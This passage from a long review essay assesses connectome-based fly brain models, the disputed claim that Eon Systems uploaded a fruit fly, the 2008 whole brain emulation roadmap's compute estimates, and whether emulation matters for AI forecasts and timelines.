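Some of the passes are weaker than they look. The sugar test is not fully independent, because Shiu and colleagues set the free parameter using the same response, though in another fly's connectome. The steering pathways passed because stimulating one side raised activity in the leg motor neurons on that side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. A real steering neuron shortens the strides on its own side, but the simulated network is silent without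 stimulation, so it has no activity to reduce.

In the navigation test, 20 simulated flies with different random inputs searched nine arenas containing 32 odor sources, most of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for the rewired control and 7% for a random walk at the same speed. Minnick and colleagues also disconnected the senses, rotated the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees, and replayed the leg commands from earlier runs. These flies reached 2% of the sources, while flies with working senses reached 94% from the same rotated start.

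These results are weaker evidence about the connectome than the percentages make them seem, because hand-set rules link the brain to the body. One rule calculates the direction of each turn from the difference in odor strength between the fly's left and right sides. The network supplies only a number, the valence, which determines whether the fly turns toward the odor or away from it, and how sharply. The body model generates the basic walking rhythm, and the leg motor neurons adjust the step size. When Minnick and colleagues disconnected the mushroom body and replaced its output with a constant valence of 1.44, close to the usual value, the fly reached all three sources in a test arena on every run.

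The network's response to odors was also unrealistic. A typical odor activated 68% of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odors in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. Different odors activated many of the same cells, and the activity, once started, continued without any odor. The main cause was a group of 105 neurons in the fly's first relay for smell. The model treated their synapses as strongly excitatory, though in flies much of this excitation passes through gap junctions. Reducing these synapses to 15% of their strength brought Kenyon cell activity close to its normal range. The APL neuron, which inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies, excited them in the model because the software had predicted the wrong transmitter. Making it inhibitory lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42%.

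### Learning to avoid an odor

Minnick and colleagues also gave their fly a form of learning, which the worm models lack. In real flies, dopamine neurons that signal punishment weaken the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons, so the fly later avoids the odor it was smelling at the time. The simulated fly used a similar rule. Before training, all 20 flies reached an odor source. After six training episodes that paired the odor with the punishment signal, none reached it, and they turned away from the odor.

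However, punishment without the odor had the same effect. The Kenyon cells were always active, so the rule weakened their synapses whether or not an odor was present. The fly had not learned to associate the odor with punishment. It did learn this association when the overactive smell synapses were reduced to 15%. Flies that received the odor and punishment together then avoided the source, while all 20 that received punishment alone still reached it.

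The researchers took the circuit for this learning from the connectome, but they supplied the learning rule and generated the punishment signal themselves. They used existing knowledge of the mushroom body to choose which synapses could change.

### Why beating a rewired control may prove little

Shiu et al. and Minnick et al. each compared the real wiring with a scrambled version. In the earlier study, sugar activated MN9 in all simulations with the real connection weights but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. This is good evidence that the model's output depends on its wiring, but weaker evidence that the real wiring is better suited to a task. As Liu (2026) explains in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelers often adjust unmeasured parameters until the real wiring works, then use the same parameters for the rewired control.

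This can create an advantage where none exists. Suppose that two wirings perform equally well on average across all plausible parameter settings. Their scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ and have correlation ρ. If a modeler keeps only the settings in which the real wiring scores above a cutoff, it will appear better by an average of

σ(1 − ρ)λ,

where λ increases as the cutoff becomes stricter. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04, and keeping the best tenth creates one of about 0.09.

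Liu compared wirings in three ways: with shared parameters tuned on the real wiring, with parameters tuned separately for each wiring, and with parameters tuned separately but restricted to values consistent with independent data. One test measured how accurately a mushroom-body model recalled which of 60 odors came with reward or punishment. With the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons, accuracy was 0.09 higher than with a shuffled version in the first two comparisons, but 0.09 lower in the third.

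The reversal depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to the α′β′ subtype. The real-wiring model learned best when that share was small, but experiments suggest it is large. At about 44%, the share implied by imaging, the real-wiring model learned adequately in only 1 of 120 parameter settings. Liu therefore attributes the result to a flaw in the model rather than concluding that the fly's wiring is bad for learning.

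The result for the head-direction circuit was much more robust. This circuit works as a compass: a bump of activity marks the fly's heading and persists in darkness. The real wiring could hold the bump in 42% of 400 parameter settings, while two kinds of random rewiring never could. The real wiring kept its advantage when Liu tuned each version separately. The third comparison had no independent data.

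Minnick and colleagues did not tune the neurons' parameters to the navigation task, so much of this criticism does not apply to them. But they scaled the valence to the intact network's average output and used the same scale for the rewired network. The rewired network's valence was positive but weak, at 0.11 compared with 1.41 for the intact network. When they fixed it at 1.44, the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources, up from 0.1. Rescaling the valence separately for each network might therefore remove much of the gap between 95% and 18%.

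Other preprints from 2026 also found that the choice of control matters:

- Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that the visual system's apparent advantage in early learning largely disappeared when both networks started from the same random parameters and the control preserved each neuron's number of connections, though the test covered at most ten training steps.
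- Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, found that a similar control reproduced the overall strength and variety of a larval network's responses, but not where signals traveled or how prominent the mushroom body was.
- Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, found that real wiring beat shuffled versions with similar connection lengths at recognizing shapes and comparing numbers of dots, but lost to versions with more long-range connections.

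The reconstructed wiring is itself uncertain. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, found that changing only the synapse-detection software for one fly changed its measured compass wiring by 78 to 83% of the smallest difference between two flies.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to groom itself and then ate, beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest achievement. The team, which included Philip Shiu, connected his brain model and the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, the virtual body that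 Minnick and colleagues later used.

The system repeats a four-step loop every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Touching food, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. Software converts the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

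Most of the hand-picked cells are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon used one type for forward speed, two for steering and a few for grooming, while MN9 controlled feeding. The system has no simulated nerve cord. It moves the legs with a controller already trained to imitate walking flies, so the brain model can set the fly's speed and direction without coordinating its steps. The visual activity had little effect on behavior, and the company called it somewhat "decorative".

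Eon Systems acknowledged most of these limits. The company wrote that its team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and that learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behavior.

Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes replacing the connectome with a simple script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body model already contains the movements. In the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, researchers who work on brain emulation add that such a body can make even random signals look like fly behavior. Brunton and colleagues' model of a fly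 body with a worm's connectome illustrates the same problem.

This is a strong objection to the video as evidence of an upload. It doesn't undermine the brain model's earlier successes, since Shiu and colleagues tested the model's predictions about specific neurons in living flies, and a three-line script could not have made those predictions.

Andregg replied to the criticism in The Verge, saying, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and described different levels of upload. The essay responds that, by this standard, the brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, as is any model that includes anatomical wiring. Degrees of emulation are a reasonable idea, but they need a measure other than how lifelike the animal looks. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes comparing the model's internal activity, including its compass signals, with a real fly's, and checking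 whether the copy carries the memories of a particular individual. Eon's account includes no such comparison, though the company said it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

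## What do these results mean for the 2008 roadmap and for AI forecasts?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is a useful standard for judging this progress because it set out in advance what would count as success and when computers might be fast enough. Some AI forecasters have treated emulation as a possible route to advanced AI. Others have used the brain's estimated computing power to estimate how large an AI system must be, which doesn't require emulating a brain. The worm and fly results matter much more for the first approach than for the second.

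### The roadmap's criteria and levels of detail

The roadmap's first two criteria require a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The third requires a model to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. The fourth requires the species' full range of behavior and learning. The fifth requires the model to resemble one particular brain more than any other and to keep most of that individual's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also list consciousness and personal identity but set these aside as too poorly understood.

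The fly models have not clearly met even the third criterion. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues predicts many responses correctly, but its neurons do not fire without input, so it has no sleeping or waking activity of its own.

A separate scale describes how much detail a model includes, with eleven levels ranging from abstract modules like those of classical AI (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages in separate compartments of each cell, and the state of neuromodulation. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and higher levels add proteins and eventually single molecules.

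In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants seemed to think emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Results since then don't settle which level is needed. The successful fly predictions came from level 4 models, while the worm's peptide signals belong to level 5 or higher.

### When would computers be fast enough?

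The roadmap estimates computing needs by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. For level 4, it assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

However, the roadmap's table gives 10¹⁸, so either the total or one of the factors is wrong by a factor of ten. The table's dates are based on the lower figure and are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy a computer that could emulate a human brain in real time. The early date holds if computing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as in supercomputers, and the late one if that growth takes 6.4 years, as in ordinary computers.

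| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as printed | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 4, if the factors are right | 10¹⁹ | about 2023 | about 2048 |
| 5, as printed | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |

A $1 billion budget would bring these dates forward by 11 to 19 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

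The 2019 date was too early. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 67 trillion FLOP/s for this kind of work. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 15,000 H100s. At the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour, $1 million would rent that many for about 33 hours.

With larger budgets, researchers have already run networks of human size. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a network of up to 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 chips in 2024, at 1/120 of real-time speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. The chips spent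 much of their time waiting for messages from one another, so communication limited the speed more than arithmetic did. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this when they noted that memory was growing faster than the speed of reading it, which might force an emulation onto many smaller processors.

### The milestones so far

The roadmap gives no dates for its scientific milestones, so a milestone that hasn't been reached is not a failed prediction. Still, according to the roadmap, there was no obstacle in 2008 to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and nobody has yet succeeded.

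| Milestone | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete scan | Reached for the wiring of worms and flies, but without much of the functional information the roadmap requires |
| Complete inventory, including electrophysiology | Not reached, even for the worm |
| Deducing function from scans | Partly reached: wiring and predicted transmitters reveal what some fly neurons do, but anatomy predicted the worm's responses poorly |
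| Worm emulation | Not reached: the best-known models crawl, but none learns |
| Insect emulation with learning | Not reached: one fly model learned to avoid an odor, using a rule its makers supplied |
| Mouse emulation | Not reached: the largest map covers 0.2% of the brain, and models cover only parts of it |

For insects, the roadmap suggests training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. No fly model has passed this test, which is much harder than walking toward food because a generic model of the species could pass it only by luck.

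### Why data became the main obstacle

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the most likely limits on large-scale emulation. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) instead identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues add that memory and the connections between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing speed does.

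The 2008 roadmap listed the deduction of function from scans as a major uncertainty, and it warned that technologies with few uses outside emulation would be the hardest to forecast. But it wrongly ranked this problem below computing power. It predicted that ordinary progress in computational neuroscience would supply good enough models, and in the worm that progress has fallen far short.

The data problem is harder to solve with money than the scanning problem. A laboratory can image dead tissue for as long as it likes, but it has to record a living brain's activity as it happens, without damaging the brain. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses for a whole brain, would produce 7,000 times as much data per second. In his *Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons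 writes that whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. Zanichelli and colleagues, like the Asterisk essay, therefore recommend studying small animals to learn how structure determines function. Nobody knows yet how well rules learned from small animals would transfer to larger brains.

Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a definition of a "minimal brain emulation", based on what a model contains. It covers wiring, cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and timing. To count as a whole brain, a model must include at least 90% of the neurons. Schons's guide gives a similar list in plain language:

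- a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons
- neurons divided into several compartments
- diverse cell types, including cells other than neurons
- connections that can grow and disappear
- neuromodulators that interact and respond to feedback
- timing accurate to a millisecond or less
- a virtual body

Shiu and colleagues' model includes 91% of FlyWire's neurons, enough to pass the size test, but it has no compartments, plasticity or neuromodulation. Even a model that met the whole definition could be inaccurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate measurement. The roadmap's tests of activity and behavior would therefore still be necessary.

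Schons gives his own estimates of cost and time in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and for both he assumes that a smaller brain comes first.

| Emulation | Cost | Date | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons, such as a fly or larval fish | About $100 million | Within 3 to 8 years | – |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
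| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons's budget for the human emulation depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. In the same essay, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is more than he allows for the whole emulation. The mouse date is also uncertain. Schons sees a path to mapping the mouse brain in about five years, but the McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15.

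Even if Schons is right, the first emulations would meet the roadmap's fourth criterion at best. He expects them to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories.

### Emulation as a route to advanced AI

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered a future where emulations arrive before other human-level AI. This was plausible because copying a brain might not require understanding how it thinks. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed whether emulation would also be safer. An emulation might inherit human motives, and people would better understand what it could do. But Bostrom worried that research toward emulation would help developers build brain-inspired AI without these advantages. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an emulation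 would in a sense be mostly aligned with human values, but argues that research toward one would do more harm than good.

The LessWrong memo disputes both hopes. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes even faster progress, with AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. Even if that happened ten years later than in the scenario, it would precede Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

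AI that capable could also speed up emulation, but the memo estimates that it would still take about a year, because much of the work is physical and has to happen in order. Learning the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. These steps add up to 7 to 20 months, though the memo's most optimistic total is about six months. However capable the AI, neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue takes several weeks. Schons also doubts that AI could remove these delays.

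**Scanning.** The memo describes a scan of a whole mouse brain by 20 electron microscopes over four years as if it had already happened, but no such scan has been done. Schons gives similar figures, 20 microscopes for about five years, as a projection from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a five-year scan would need 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of the memo's 80. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years rather than 190,000.

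The memo favors expansion microscopy, which might reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. But this estimate combines the resolution of one existing system with the speed of another, and nobody has built a microscope that achieves both.

The memo treats the rules for learning, or plasticity, as the biggest unknown. Imaging a synapse in full detail destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot use it to watch the same synapse change over hours or days. Sleep loss, hormones and common psychiatric drugs all affect learning or mood, which suggests that small errors in the learning rules could change an emulated person's character. The author estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million and that 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not know how many are necessary.

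The fly model that learned supports this concern, because its learning rule did not come from the connectome. But the memo may be too optimistic about short-term activity, which its author calls probably tractable. Although the equations for a single neuron are well established, researchers could not determine the strengths of the worm's neural connections from anatomy alone.

**Computing.** The memo starts from a detailed model in the 2025 report that needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 200,000 H100s. Schons gives a total of about 10¹⁹. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that is at most 3.4 × 10¹⁷, about a fortieth of the memo's total. The difference is probably because the per-neuron figure leaves out synapses, which account for 98% of the computation in the memo's estimate.

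Most synapses are idle at any given moment, so a program that updates them only when a signal arrives could run 10 to 50 times faster. Memory then becomes the main limit. The memo's author estimates that an emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, that is 38,000 to 63,000 chips, but the memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000. The lower half of that range depends on discarding many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them. Schons's figure of 20,000 chips matches the memo's central estimate, but the two are not independent, because the memo's author relied heavily on the 2025 report.

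An emulation on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. Each hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour from a highly paid professional. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for these rough calculations, so the exact ratios may be unreliable. But the conclusion that early emulations would be uncompetitive with AI could hold even if the estimates are far off.

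The memo's safety argument is less decisive. Its author thinks an inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who is drunk or mentally ill, which is a reasonable concern. The author also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human. This point is weaker, because researchers could also measure every simulated neuron in an emulation, though they have far less practice at interpreting brains this way.

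Emulation might still matter if governments halted AI development for long enough to finish it. The memo's author puts the probability of this at about 1%, by multiplying two guesses, a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that politics would permit the halt. Bostrom worries that emulation research could speed up AI development, but the memo's author estimates that $100 million of it would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

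### The brain as a yardstick

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as a brain. One of its methods uses a simple product:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse.

Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and treats this "brain-equivalent" purely as a unit of measurement.

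Researchers can make this kind of estimate from a synapse count and an assumption about which details matter, without knowing which neurons connect or how strongly. The estimate can therefore be useful even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

Emulating a brain can also take far more computation than matching its abilities. A program can add two numbers with one operation, while a simulation of every transistor in a pocket calculator would need a huge number of operations to do the same. The roadmap contains estimates of both kinds. Hans Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second by comparing the retina with image-processing programs that do a similar job and scaling up to the whole brain. A model that calculates the voltage in 10,000 compartments of every neuron needs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 12,000 times as many operations.

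Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra combined these and other anchors with trends in hardware, algorithms and spending, and reached a median date of around 2050.

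In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for forecasters to predict AI's arrival from the brain's computation. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Measurements of what AI systems can do now give forecasters more direct evidence. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, for example, drew on the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

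Better connectomes could improve forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick for AI, but only slightly. The memo assumes 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain and the roadmap 10¹⁵, so an exact count might change an estimate by a factor of about six. Carlsmith's range for the number of operations per spike is wider, covering a factor of 100. Simple model neurons have worked in fly simulations, which is modest evidence for the lower end of that range, though predicting a feeding response is much easier than reproducing human thought. Training is far more uncertain still, since Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. A connectome can't narrow that gap, because it shows the wiring that evolution and learning produced, not how much computation an AI system would need to acquire the same abilities.
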